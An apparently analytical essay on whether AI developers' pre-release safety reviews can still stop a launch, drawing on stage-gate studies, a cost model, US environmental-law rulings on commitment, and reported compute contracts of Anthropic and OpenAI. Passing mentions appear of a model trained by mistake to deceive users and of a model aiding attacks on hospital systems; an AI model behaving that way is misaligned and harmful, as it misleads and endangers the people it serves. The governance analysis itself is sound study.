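*Stage-Gate Escalation* (2020) studied how gates fail, using records from the phone maker Sony Ericsson. Early in a project, so much was uncertain that reviewers could hardly show that a business case was wrong. Later they could have checked it, but by then the staff were focused on finishing and had little interest in revising it. When someone did revise a case downwards, the project got more attention from the organisation, which appeared to make cancellation less likely. The researchers found the same pattern at a second company.

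Holding reviews earlier creates a serious difficulty. At Sony Ericsson, reviewers had the most freedom to stop a project when they knew the least about it, and AI developers may have the same trouble with reviews held before training. Managers may also be more reluctant to end a project when the product is innovative. Schmidt and Calantone suggested in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* that excitement about the product causes this reluctance, and Biyalogorsky and his co-authors cite the experiment in that paper as evidence that it does.

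### When the calculation favours going ahead

A simple model shows how an unbiased company can approve a release late that it would have refused early. Let V be the value of the release to the company, c the cost it still has to pay, and D the loss it suffers if it does not release, such as contract penalties and lost customers. Let p be the probability that something goes badly wrong, and H the harm the company would bear if it did.

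Going ahead is worth V − c − pH to the company. Not going ahead is worth −D. The money already spent appears in neither expression, because the company cannot get it back either way. Going ahead is therefore the better choice when

p < (V + D − c) / H

The numbers in this example are invented and can be in any unit of money. Before training, the release is worth 10 (V), the remaining work costs 4 (c), serious harm would cost 100 (H), and cancelling would cost 0 (D) because nobody has promised the model to anyone. The company should go ahead if the chance of serious harm is below (V + D − c) / H, which is (10 + 0 − 4) / 100, or 6%. By the release gate, the company has already paid for almost everything, so c is 0.2, and it has signed up customers, so D is 3. The limit is now (10 + 3 − 0.2) / 100, or 12.8%.

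The company now tolerates more than twice as much risk as it did at the start, even with no bias in its decisions. Costs it has already paid account for 3.8 of the 6.8 percentage points of increase, and commitments it has made account for the other 3. If its experts put the risk at 9%, the same executives with the same evidence would refuse to begin the project but approve the release.

The same logic can justify releasing a product that nobody would have started. Suppose a rival launches first and V falls to 3. A company that foresaw this before training would not begin, because the product would bring in less than its cost of 4, but one that learned of it at the release gate would still go ahead at any risk below 5.8%. The plane in Arkes and Blumer's story is a similar case. Such cases are why the share of people who finish a project is weak evidence of bias unless the experimenter controls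 the cost of finishing.

People can also exploit this deliberately. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building new plants before opponents noticed. He expected that by the time they challenged the licence, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody sensible would stop the work. Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, but if finishing a plant costs far less than building one, a sensible official might well let it open. The executive's plan would then work without anyone falling for the sunk cost fallacy.

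Bias and calculation can also add to each other. Suppose the true risk is 14%, so the company in the example should not release the model as it stands. If its reviewers formed a good opinion of the model months ago and now estimate the risk at 12%, they will approve it. Under the 6% limit that applied before training, they would still have rejected it despite the same error.

The 6% figure assumes that the company decides once, before training, and cannot stop later. A company that can stop later may reasonably start a riskier project. Suppose there is a 70% chance that testing will show a risk of 1%, and a 30% chance that it will show a risk of 25%. The average risk is 8.2%, which is too high for a company that has to decide before training. With a release gate, the company can train the model, release it if the risk is 1%, and cancel if it is 25%. Its expected gain is then about 1.5, after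 counting the training cost and the chance of paying D for nothing. If the gate then turns out not to work, the company will have started more dangerous projects than it would have without a gate.

### Delay is cheaper than cancellation

Reviewers at a gate can usually do more than approve or cancel a project. *Assessment of Back Up Plan Delay and Waiver* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2017) studies the options of switching to a back-up plan, postponing the decision, or letting the project through despite an unmet requirement. For an AI company, the obvious alternative to cancelling is to hold the model back for a few weeks and add safeguards.

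Suppose delaying the release to repair the model costs the company 0.5 in total. Delaying is better than releasing at once if the fall in risk, multiplied by H, is more than 0.5. With H at 100, the repair only has to lower the risk by more than half a percentage point. The table shows the company's gain or loss from each choice at the release gate for two models, one that is easy to repair and another that is more dangerous and harder to repair.

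| | Release now | Delay and repair | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair cuts the risk from 8% to 4% | 1.8 | 5.3 | −3 |
| Repair cuts the risk from 20% to 15% | −10.2 | −5.7 | −3 |

The company should delay the first model and cancel the second. Cancelling is best only if the danger is large and the company cannot fix it at a reasonable cost. So a company that weighed these factors correctly every time would often change its safeguards or launch date and seldom drop a model. The weak form of the claim about release gates predicts the same pattern, so a record of many delays and few cancellations would not show that executives were biased or ignored their reviewers.

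However, if postponing a launch by six weeks would lose the company its biggest customer, the delay might cost 5 instead of 0.5. The company would then release the first model immediately at a risk of 8%, even though engineers could have halved that risk. A fixed launch date can therefore do harm even when nobody would have considered cancelling the launch.

### When other people bear the harm

In reality, much of the harm could fall on people who have no part in the decision, though we have assumed so far that the company bears all of it. If an AI model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, the developer might face lawsuits and lose customers, but the patients would suffer most.

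Suppose the total harm is still 100 but the company would bear only 25. The highest risk of harm it would accept rises from 6% to 24% before training and from 12.8% to 51.2% at the release gate, so it could release a model that was slightly more likely than not to cause serious harm. If it would bear no more than 12.8, releasing the model would be worthwhile for the company even if harm were certain. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so in a large enough disaster others bear most of the damage, whatever the law provides.

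A public authority would also measure the loss from not releasing differently. If customers buy a rival's model instead, the company loses 3 but the rival gains some of it, so the authority would not count the whole loss. It would, however, want to count benefits to users that the company cannot charge for.

How directors understand their job also affects how much weight they give to other people. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, Armstrong had groups role-play company boards facing a decision that could harm outsiders. He told some boards to represent everyone with an interest in the company, and gave others members drawn from the different interest groups. Both kinds also received information about the effects on stockholders, employees and customers. Of these 116 boards, 22% chose the highly irresponsible option, a smaller share than among boards without these changes. Because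 the boards got the information along with the new instructions or members, it is hard to tell which helped. The participants also had no bonuses at stake.

### Which remedies suit which explanation

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested five ways of getting managers to give up a failing product. Giving managers better information did little, as did asking them to set their own stopping rule at launch. A rule set for them in advance worked better, and handing the decision to someone new worked slightly better still. No method completely removed the bias toward continuing. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested a change of decision-maker in a working organisation and found support for it under some conditions.

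If Biyalogorsky and his co-authors are right that old beliefs are the main reason failing projects continue, a new reviewer should also not have seen the early forecasts. The reviewer might read the test results and write down a judgement before seeing the case for launch.

Some other popular remedies look weak. Arkes and Blumer found that economics students who had studied sunk costs that term did no better on the ski question than psychology students, although that question is a poor test of the sunk cost effect. Holding people accountable for their decisions looks less promising than it once did, because a 2021 attempt to replicate the main study failed, according to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, a record of replications.

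None of this helps much if the company has calculated correctly, because a new executive with the same bonus and the same customers to satisfy will also accept a risk of 12.8%. The company's decision will change only if its incentives change.

A rule fixed in advance can hold the company to its original limit of 6% if the penalty for breaking it is large enough, which in the example means 6.8. A rule the company can rewrite without penalty would not change its calculation, though it might still help against bias. Making the company liable for all the harm would cut its limit at the release gate from 51.2% to 12.8%, but no further, because liability does not reverse the effect of money already spent. An earlier gate would apply while c is still high, if reviewers could estimate the risk that soon. The company could also keep D low, for instance by signing contracts that let it supply an older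 model.

An outside reviewer with no early enthusiasm to defend and no revenue to lose could help with both problems. But outsiders can be too cautious, because people will blame them if a model they approved does harm, and hardly anyone will notice the benefits of one they refused. Commercial gates carry a similar risk. *Get fat fast* asks whether stage-gate reviews also lead companies to throw out projects that would have succeeded.

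## How can an outsider tell when a decision has really been taken?

A company signs and dates its release approval, but not the real decision to release. Anyone who already thinks safety gates are a formality can find an earlier commitment behind almost any launch, so the claim that the decision came before the gate needs a test that could show it to be false.

Cantarelli and colleagues examined decisions about the Betuweroute railway by asking whether politicians could still have reversed course at each one. They listed five decisions that came before the formal one and took this to suggest lock-in. But a railway that parliament was still free to refuse would also have earlier decisions behind it, so the list alone doesn't show lock-in. That depends on whether politicians could still have reversed course, and the researchers had no fixed rule for judging this.

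American courts have had to develop rules for telling when a decision was made. Environmental law often requires a public body to study a project's effects before approving it, and opponents sometimes sue because they believe the study came after the decision. Judges then have to work out when the body committed itself, using its contracts and emails as evidence.

### An agreement to hunt whales

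Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency can begin with a short environmental assessment, but must write a full environmental impact statement if it finds that the effects would be significant. The agency may still choose a harmful option once it has studied the harm, as the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* explains. A NEPA review is therefore like a safety gate whose reviewers can inform the decision but not veto it.

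The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) on a case involving the Makah, a tribe in Washington State with a treaty right to hunt whales. The tribe stopped hunting in the 1920s, after commercial whaling had nearly wiped out the gray whale, and wanted to resume once the species came off the endangered list in 1994. It asked the US government to seek a quota from the International Whaling Commission.

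In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed a contract with the tribe, promising to propose a quota and help manage the hunt. The agency circulated a draft environmental assessment only in August 1997, after a lawyer for two campaign groups had complained. On 13 October it signed a second agreement with the tribe. Four days later it published the final assessment, which found no significant effect. The whaling commission's meeting opened the next day.

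Two of the three judges ruled that the review had come too late. Under earlier cases, an agency had to complete its review before making any "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and the majority dated that commitment to March 1996. If the assessment had found a serious effect, NOAA might have had to break its contract, because it had not made its promise depend on the result of the review. The assessment also warned that any sign of the government withdrawing its support would probably cause a dispute with the tribe. The majority thought this warning strongly suggested that officials were predisposed to find no significant effect.

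The court suspended the agreement and ordered a new assessment. If opponents challenged that one too, the agencies would have to prove that they had carried it out objectively. In a later case, the same court held that the agencies needed to write a full impact statement.

Judge Kleinfeld, dissenting, accepted the rule but thought NOAA had kept its options open, because the tribe could not hunt until the commission had approved a quota and the agency had issued regulations. The second contract did not oblige the agency to issue them. He also argued that officials usually know what they want before they commission a study, so judges should look for errors in the study itself, and that the majority had identified none. He warned that if judges treated every written preference as evidence of bias, officials would stop writing their preferences down.

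Both sides' tests have problems when applied to AI companies. The majority called the commitment irreversible, yet the court was able to suspend it. The contract shows when backing out became difficult, which may be well before it became impossible. Kleinfeld's test dates the decision too late. It treats a decision as open while any approval is still to come, so a release gate could never count as coming after the decision, because the chief executive always still has to sign.

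### A house called Tara

The Supreme Court of California's *Save Tara v. City of W. Hollywood* (2008) offers a more useful test. West Hollywood owned a 1923 house, known locally as Tara, and wanted developers to build about 35 flats there for elderly people on low incomes. In late 2003 the federal government awarded the project $4.2 million. A city official then told a critic that the city would consider variations but was obliged to continue with senior housing.

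In May 2004 the city council approved an agreement to transfer the land and lend the developers up to $1 million. The transfer and about half of the loan depended on the project satisfying California's environmental review law. The city would lend the other half, about $475,000, regardless, and would not get it back if it later refused the project. Under the agreement, the developers would also move the existing tenants out before the city gave its final approval.

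The court rejected the rules proposed by both sides. The city argued that it had not committed itself, because the agreement was conditional. That rule would let political and financial momentum build before anyone studied the effects. The city's opponents argued that a city must complete its review before making any agreement about a project defined well enough to assess. That would force cities to pay for long studies before they could reach even preliminary agreements with developers.

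The court asked whether the city had committed itself "as a practical matter" to the project, or to particular features of it, in a way that ruled out protective measures or alternatives, including dropping the project. It said judges should look at the surrounding circumstances as well as the contract. In this case, the city had publicly announced that the project would go ahead, put money into it and begun planning to move the tenants. Staff had already ruled out using the site as a park, library or cultural centre. The court stressed that officials' enthusiasm alone would rarely be enough to show commitment.

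The city's housing manager had told the council that the remaining steps were "not a rubber stamp" because the council still had real choices to make about the design. The court agreed that some details were open but held that the city had approved the project in substance. The weak form of the claim about release gates rests on the same distinction between shaping a project and refusing it.

The court ordered the city to cancel its approvals and reconsider them in light of a full environmental report. The city had completed such a report in 2006, during the lawsuit, and might not need a new one. The judges also decided the timing question without deferring to the city, because an agency that could choose what counted as its approval could always claim to have done the review in time.

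The invented AI company promised its model to a large customer on 3 March. If the contract made no exception for a failed safety review, *Metcalf* would suggest that the company committed itself then. An exception would help the company's case, but under *Save Tara* an investigator would also look at what the company did next. For example, switching off the older model that the customer relied on would suggest commitment, much as moving the tenants out did in that case.

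### What the 2025 changes left standing

Federal environmental review has become weaker since *Metcalf*. The majority in that case relied partly on the White House Council on Environmental Quality's NEPA regulations, which required agencies to start their reviews as early as possible. The Council withdrew those regulations in February 2025 and later made the withdrawal final, according to JD Supra's *CEQ Finalizes Rescission of NEPA Implementing Regulations*. Martin and Perls (2025) report in *Decoding Agencies’ New NEPA Procedures* that several agencies have since replaced much of their own regulations with procedures that the agencies say do not have the force of law.

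In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), the US Supreme Court also ruled that judges must give agencies substantial deference over which effects to study. Lower courts had overturned only three agency actions between that ruling and March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026).

The statute behind the *Metcalf* test is still in force. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), the Federal Register notice withdrawing the regulations, confirms that an impact statement must still cover the option of no action and any irreversible commitments of resources. At least one court has also kept the rule on timing. In a Montana case described in the National Law Review, the judge held that the review must come before an agency enables or commits to a project.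 *Save Tara* rests on California law, so the federal changes do not affect it.

Courts still disagree about how early opponents can challenge a decision. In March 2026 a federal judge held that the Forest Service's timber targets were part of a years-long process and not a final action that opponents could challenge, according to ELR's *Chattooga Conservancy v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2026). An AI company's internal target date might be similar.

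In October the Supreme Court heard a dispute over the Air Force's application to renew a permit for burning and detonating old explosives on a beach in Guam. Opponents say the Air Force committed itself to a method and a place by applying, while the Air Force says the application only starts a process. Howard University News Service's *From Tarague Beach to the Supreme Court* reports that Chief Justice Roberts asked whether the Air Force's action could ever be reviewed on the Air Force's view. Justice Sotomayor worried that a late ruling could undo years of work.

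Outsiders may soon have less time to bring such cases. On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed a law to speed up permits (CBS News, *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*). Before it passed, the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries warned that it would cut the time for suing over a project from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026).

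### Signs of an early commitment

The two rulings suggest what to look for before a model's release. Every sign in this checklist can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company sets a public launch date before safety tests end | Customers need a date to plan around, and the company is willing to move it | They can see the date, but often not when testing ended |
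| Customers already have a promise of access | The contract allows a delay or an older model | Seldom, because most contracts are confidential |
| The company has no alternative plan | The older model will stay on sale, so nobody needs to write a plan | They can see whether the older model is due to close, but not internal plans |
| Objectors must prove that the model is dangerous | The team has already made a good case for safety, and reviewers are asking critics for new evidence | They can read the published standard, but only insiders know how reviewers apply it |
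| The company or its managers face penalties for not shipping | The penalties are small or do not apply to safety delays | Rarely, unless a lawsuit or a leak reveals them |

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. Missing evidence is a reason to wait if the team must show that its model is safe enough, but it favours release if objectors must show that the model is dangerous. In the second case, a company can make approval more likely by testing less.

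Some signs are stronger evidence of a late gate than others. Suppose companies announce a date before testing ends in 90% of launches with a late gate and 70% of launches with a live one, meaning a gate that can still change the outcome. (All the figures here are invented.) An investigator who initially thought the two kinds of gate equally likely should raise the chance of a late gate only to 56% after seeing such a date. If heavy penalties with no exception for safety occur in 40% of late cases and 10% of live ones, finding them instead would raise the chance to 80%. An investigator who finds both signs should be careful about counting them as separate evidence, because the same launch plan may have produced both.

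A public date is the easiest sign for outsiders to see but probably among the weakest, while contracts and bonuses are mostly hidden. Kleinfeld's warning applies here too. If companies know that investigators are looking for these signs, staff may stop putting them in writing. Contract terms are harder to hide completely because the customer also has a copy.

### What each view predicts

Even a company that committed itself early might change course after a bad test result, so the best way to judge a gate is by what happens after one. Bad results will change launch dates or outcomes if the gate is live, but not if it comes after the decision. The weak form of the claim falls between these two cases.

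| After a bad result | Strong form: the gate changes nothing | Weak form: the gate changes only how and when | Live gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch date | Stays the same | May move | Moves if repairs need time |
| Safeguards and access | Stay the same | May change | Change if that would reduce the danger enough |
| A serious danger that nobody can fix | The model ships as planned | The model ships, perhaps later or to fewer people | The model does not ship |

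Good test results are very little help in working out when a release was decided, because we would expect a model with good results to ship on time whether the decision came before or after testing. Investigators need to define a bad result before they look at what the company did. They could use the threshold from the version of the company's safety framework that applied when testing began. If they used a later version, the company could have raised the threshold after a bad result and reported that the model had passed.

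Launch dates also slip for ordinary reasons, so investigators need to compare launches that had bad test results with launches that had good ones. Suppose three of 15 launches with good results slipped, or 20%. If one of five launches with bad results also slipped, the rate is the same and there is no sign that the results affected the dates. If four of the five slipped, the gate probably made a difference, because chance alone would put at least four of the seven delays in the group with bad results only about 3% of the time.

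The reason for a change also matters. The *Metcalf* majority found that the US withdrew its first proposal for a Makah whaling quota in June 1996 because it did not have enough votes, and not to reconsider the environmental effects. The withdrawal therefore did not show that the government was still open to changing its mind. A company may similarly delay an AI model for commercial reasons. The evidence that a safety gate could still affect the release is much stronger if a dated test result came before the delay and the company used the time to fix the problem the test had found.

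The weak form is harder to test, because a gate that could still stop a release would also mostly lead to delays and added safeguards. An outsider can tell the two apart only when a review finds a serious danger that the company cannot reasonably fix. If the company releases the model anyway, that is strong evidence that holding it back was no longer an option, although the company may instead have decided at the last moment that the risk was worth taking.

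## What is already fixed when a model reaches its release gate?

Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power that run until 2045, long after it will have withdrawn every model it sells today. It must pay much of what it owes under these contracts whether or not a particular model passes its safety review. A developer at the release gate has also spent heavily on research, may have moved engineers to the next model, and has often told customers what to expect. Some of these commitments make it hard to drop the model under review, while others only make it hard to go for long without releasing a good model.

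### Computing contracts

AI developers rent much of their computing capacity from cloud companies, which must build data centres before earning anything from them. To share that risk, a cloud company may require a minimum payment, which the customer owes even if it uses less. For example, a developer that had promised to spend at least 100 but needed only 70 worth of computing would still owe the other 30.

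Anthropic has published many of its terms because it wanted to sell shares on the stock market. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on 26 October, and the company has amended it since. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments Anthropic owed as of 2 November: $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033.

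Anthropic can leave any of the three contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a post from a site that tracks computing deals. It can also refuse blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Neither right would apply if a model failed its safety review.

These minimums are only about 31% of the $900.9 billion Anthropic has signed for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes that total from the amendment of 10 November. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year after 30 September 2026, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

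The commitments have also grown quickly. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a September Reuters story published by KSL, describes a confidential draft of the prospectus with a total of at least $518 billion. The two totals may not cover the same things, but the minimum for Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion in the draft to $44.9 billion in November.

Anthropic may still avoid some of these payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that, at the start of November, $213.8 billion of the total came from agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions, such as a supplier still needing to secure financing. But these agreements made up only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due within a year, so about 94% of the first year's payments were firm, compared with 76% of the total.

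The most flexible large deal is between Anthropic and SpaceX. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic had agreed as of May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice at the start of December 2026, it would owe about $3.75 billion for the notice period instead of $37.5 billion for the rest of the term.

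OpenAI has no public prospectus, so its position is less clear. It told investors in February that it would spend around $600 billion on computing, and a July presentation raised the figure to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Both figures are projections, which a company can revise without paying anyone.

AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The count is probably high, because it includes the full value of deals that only set an upper limit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave a similar figure in September, $750 billion. Most of OpenAI's cancellation terms are not public. Oracle insisted in November that its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*), but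 that doesn't establish what OpenAI would owe if it cancelled.

### How the bills affect a release decision

A payment that a company owes whether or not it releases a model should not affect the release decision, just as money already spent should not. The contracts behind such payments start to matter when the company needs the revenue from that model to pay its suppliers.

Anthropic could probably hold a new model back for several months and still pay every supplier. Sean puts its cash, short-term investments and unused credit at $146.7 billion, about twice what it owes for computing over the year. Its existing models also brought in $16.96 billion in the third quarter.

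Anthropic could not go for years without competitive models. After the first year, its commitments through 2030 average about $117 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue annualizes to only $68 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's warning that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

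Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile. A company that can pay its bills with growth that low can afford to delay a release when growth is normal. Anthropic has since signed its Google and Amazon contracts, so it may now have less room for a delay.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports Anthropic's warning to investors that failing to meet some obligations could cause defaults on others, bring forward debt repayments and put its access to computing at risk. A six-week delay would be very unlikely to cause this, though a long run of failed models might.

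Idle machines create more immediate pressure, because a developer cannot save unused computing time for later. Anthropic's computing bill for the year averages about $1.4 billion a week. If a tenth of that capacity stood idle for six weeks, the company would waste about $800 million.

In 2026, though, developers have been short of computing capacity. OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September to protect capacity for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company this short of capacity can easily reassign machines it had set aside for a delayed model. If demand fell, the same contracts would give it a stronger reason to release something that customers would pay to use.

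OpenAI has also interrupted work despite its contracts. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause came during development, not at a release gate, but it is good evidence that having paid for computing does not force a company to continue a particular run. Safety work can also use some of the capacity, since OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitored.

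Anthropic's prospectus gives investors less reassurance about safety than about money. The company warned that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. This warning is not a promise to delay a release until safety work catches up. Anthropic also disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model, according to a headline in Radar Digital. Whatever the cause, the company's training schedule evidently has some slack.

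### Money already spent on the model

Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on running its models for customers. Research and development made up about 80% of the two combined. By the time a model reaches its release gate, the developer has spent nearly all of the research money that goes into it.

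The $9.7 billion went on future models and the $2.4 billion on models that Anthropic had already released, so the 80% is not the share of one model's cost that comes before its gate. A model under review will also have running costs if it goes on sale, and these could be large for a popular model.

Developers spend research money on many experiments to find out which data and training methods work, and then on a final training run that uses what they learned to produce the model. If reviewers reject the model, its replacement may need a new final run, but the engineers keep the lessons from the experiments.

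Suppose a developer spent 10 units of money on research, with 8 going to experiments and 2 to the final run. Replacing the model would cost about 2. If the experiments had cost 2 and the final run 8, replacing it would cost about 8. The replacement could cost less if engineers could start from an earlier checkpoint, and more if the review showed that the experimental results were misleading.

Anthropic's $9.7 billion combines both kinds of spending, and developers seldom publish the split. A large research bill is therefore weak evidence that a company is stuck with its current model. An investigator would need to know how much of the work the company would have to repeat to replace that model.

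### Staff, partners and launch dates

Public evidence on staffing is very limited. Companies do not usually announce when engineers move from one model to the next, and outsiders cannot reliably work this out from job advertisements or system card credits.

Moving staff to the next model early can make a flaw in the current model harder to fix, but it can also make that model easier to drop. Suppose the invented company from earlier moved 40 of its 50 post-training engineers to its next model on 1 September. If testers found a serious flaw on 20 September, the ten who remained might need months to repair it, unless managers called the others back. But the next model would also be about three weeks further along, so the company could more easily drop the current one and wait.

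We know a little more about customers. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. These customers can switch to a rival if a new model is late, but they have not necessarily bought the right to that model. Anthropic has also been moving customers to multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver. That total does not show how many customers, if any, Anthropic had promised a specific model by a specific date, which is the kind of promise that would matter most at a gate.

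Anthropic's partners could also add pressure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its computing, sell its models to their customers, invest in it and develop rival models, according to KSL. Anthropic told investors that these roles create incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own. A partner that has prepared its sales staff for a launch may want it to happen on time. But the partner can earn money by renting out the computing during a delay, and it may not mind if a rival's model is late. Outsiders have little evidence about how partners behave when a safety review could delay a launch.

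An announced date is easier to study and usually cheaper to change. A company that misses it may be embarrassed and lose some sales, but nobody can demand a penalty unless a contract repeats the date. For instance, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 in October 2026 and released GPT-6.2 in November.

The cost of rejecting a model depends heavily on how soon the next one will be ready. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month. If reviewers reject it, the company loses about $1 billion in revenue if the successor is two months away, or $6 billion if it is a year away. A company that releases models often can therefore skip one at lower cost, at least if the next has a good chance of passing.

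If a model has a flaw, its successor may have it too, because successive models often share data, training methods and sometimes an underlying base model. A fast release schedule can also become a commitment, because customers and investors come to expect something new every few months, even if they may not care which checkpoint the company sells.

### One model or the whole product line?

Most of the large commitments described so far require a company to keep selling good models rather than to sell the particular one under review. When Anthropic signed the contract in March 2026, it could not have promised Google a particular model for 2033, because engineers had not designed it yet.

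Railways seem to be different from data centres. The tunnels and embankments of a half-built railway can't be moved, so if the government chooses another route, builders have to start most of the work again, whereas a data centre can switch to another model. In the passage Willison quotes, SpaceX described training its own Grok 5 at the Colossus II data centre while renting out capacity to Anthropic there and at a sister site. If computing capacity can move between competitors, it can also move between two versions of Claude.

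On this view, the lock-in research applies poorly to release gates. The Dutch government could not have used the Betuweroute's tunnels for a different freight line, but an AI developer that rejects a model loses a final training run and some time while keeping its data centres, most of its staff and much of what it learned.

Cantarelli and colleagues say there was no longer a way back on the Betuweroute railway in 1992, but builders had not yet laid any track. Parliament could still have cancelled the line without wasting any construction work. If politicians really had committed themselves by then, they did so through planning procedures, public arguments and their own reputations. AI executives can commit themselves in the same way, and flexible data centres will not help a chief executive back out of a launch on which they have staked the company's reputation.

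The same researchers distinguished commitment to a project from commitment to its specification. In AI, the equivalent of the project may be a product line rather than a single model. HSL-South, where the required speed limited the choice of route, is the more useful comparison. An AI company might similarly be free to change the model but not the level of ability it has promised. According to Mills, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier intelligence.

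Whether replacing a model reduces the danger depends on what the reviewers found. If a mistake in training taught the model to deceive its users, engineers may be able to correct it and release a safe successor that is about as capable. But if any model this capable could help criminals break into a hospital's computers, an equally capable successor will have the same problem until the company improves its safeguards. In that case, a commitment to release some strong model soon is almost as dangerous as a commitment to release this one.

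Competition makes it harder to wait for better safeguards. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September 2026 that the company might coordinate a slowdown with other developers but that rivals could refuse. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. He also reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to speed up its own research. If he is right, the fear of falling behind may affect reviews during development even more than reviews at release.

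Falling behind briefly may hurt a developer less than executives fear. Anthropic had what Mowshowitz calls a rough patch in the third quarter, when people disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Its revenue still grew 47% from the previous quarter. Prediction markets' estimate of the company's value fell only about 4% when the figure came out, although he thinks traders already knew about the trouble. This is one quarter at one company in a booming market, and revenue might have grown much faster with better models, but it suggests that a developer can survive a few months with a weaker product.

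Investors have limited formal power to force a release at Anthropic. According to the company's prospectus, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. A founder-controlled company has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The law also requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

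These rules make it hard for outside shareholders to dismiss a board that delays a model, but investors who lose confidence can still refuse to provide more money. Anthropic intends to pay for its computing partly by raising money from them, Radar Digital reports. The founders and employees also own shares, so they would lose money if the price fell. As with the computing contracts, though, investors mostly want growth, and they would have little reason to insist on a particular model if a safer one could deliver that growth a few weeks later.

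The difference between committing to one model and committing to a product line therefore depends on whether the company has a replacement. A company with another strong model almost ready can treat its commitments as applying to the product line. If nothing else will be ready for a year, the customers, suppliers and investors waiting for a strong model are in practice waiting for the one at the gate.

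The table sets out the main commitments. Entries on staffing, partners and customer promises are judgements, because companies publish so little about them.

| Commitment | Usual timing | Cost of reversal | What it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum payments for computing | Years before the models that will use it | Very high: the developer pays even for capacity it does not use | The whole company |
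| Computing that the developer can cancel | Months or years ahead | Moderate: about $3.75 billion for 90 days' notice on SpaceX's May 2026 terms | The whole company |
| Research experiments | Before and during development | The money is gone, but later models can use the results | Mostly the whole company |
| Final training run | Shortly before the gate | The developer may have to pay for a new run | One model |
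| Moving staff to the next model | Probably weeks or months before release | Low in money, but bringing people back delays the next model | Neither firmly: repair gets harder and replacement easier |
| Promise of a named model to a customer | Before or during testing | From nothing to a heavy penalty, depending on the contract | One model, unless the customer will accept another |
| Preparations by sales partners | Probably weeks before launch | Lost sales and some goodwill | One model at first, though partners can often sell its successor |
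| Public launch date | Before or after testing ends | Usually embarrassment and some lost sales | One model if the company has named it |
| Regular release schedule | Builds up over several releases | Low for one missed release, higher for several | The whole company |
| Need to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors | All the time | Low for a short delay, potentially ruinous over years | The whole company, but one model if no replacement is near |

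## At which points must AI developers take a safety decision?

OpenAI's rules can require a safety decision while a model is in training, again before employees use it for real work, and again before customers get it. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards were not ready, but it dropped that promise in February 2026 and now relies more on regular public reports. The law in Europe and the United States mostly applies at release.

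The table compares the rules as of early December 2026, except that the Google DeepMind row follows that company's September 2025 framework.

| | Before training | During training | Before staff use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fixed condition since February 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months | Alignment review | System card, plus an update to the risk assessment if the model is much more capable |
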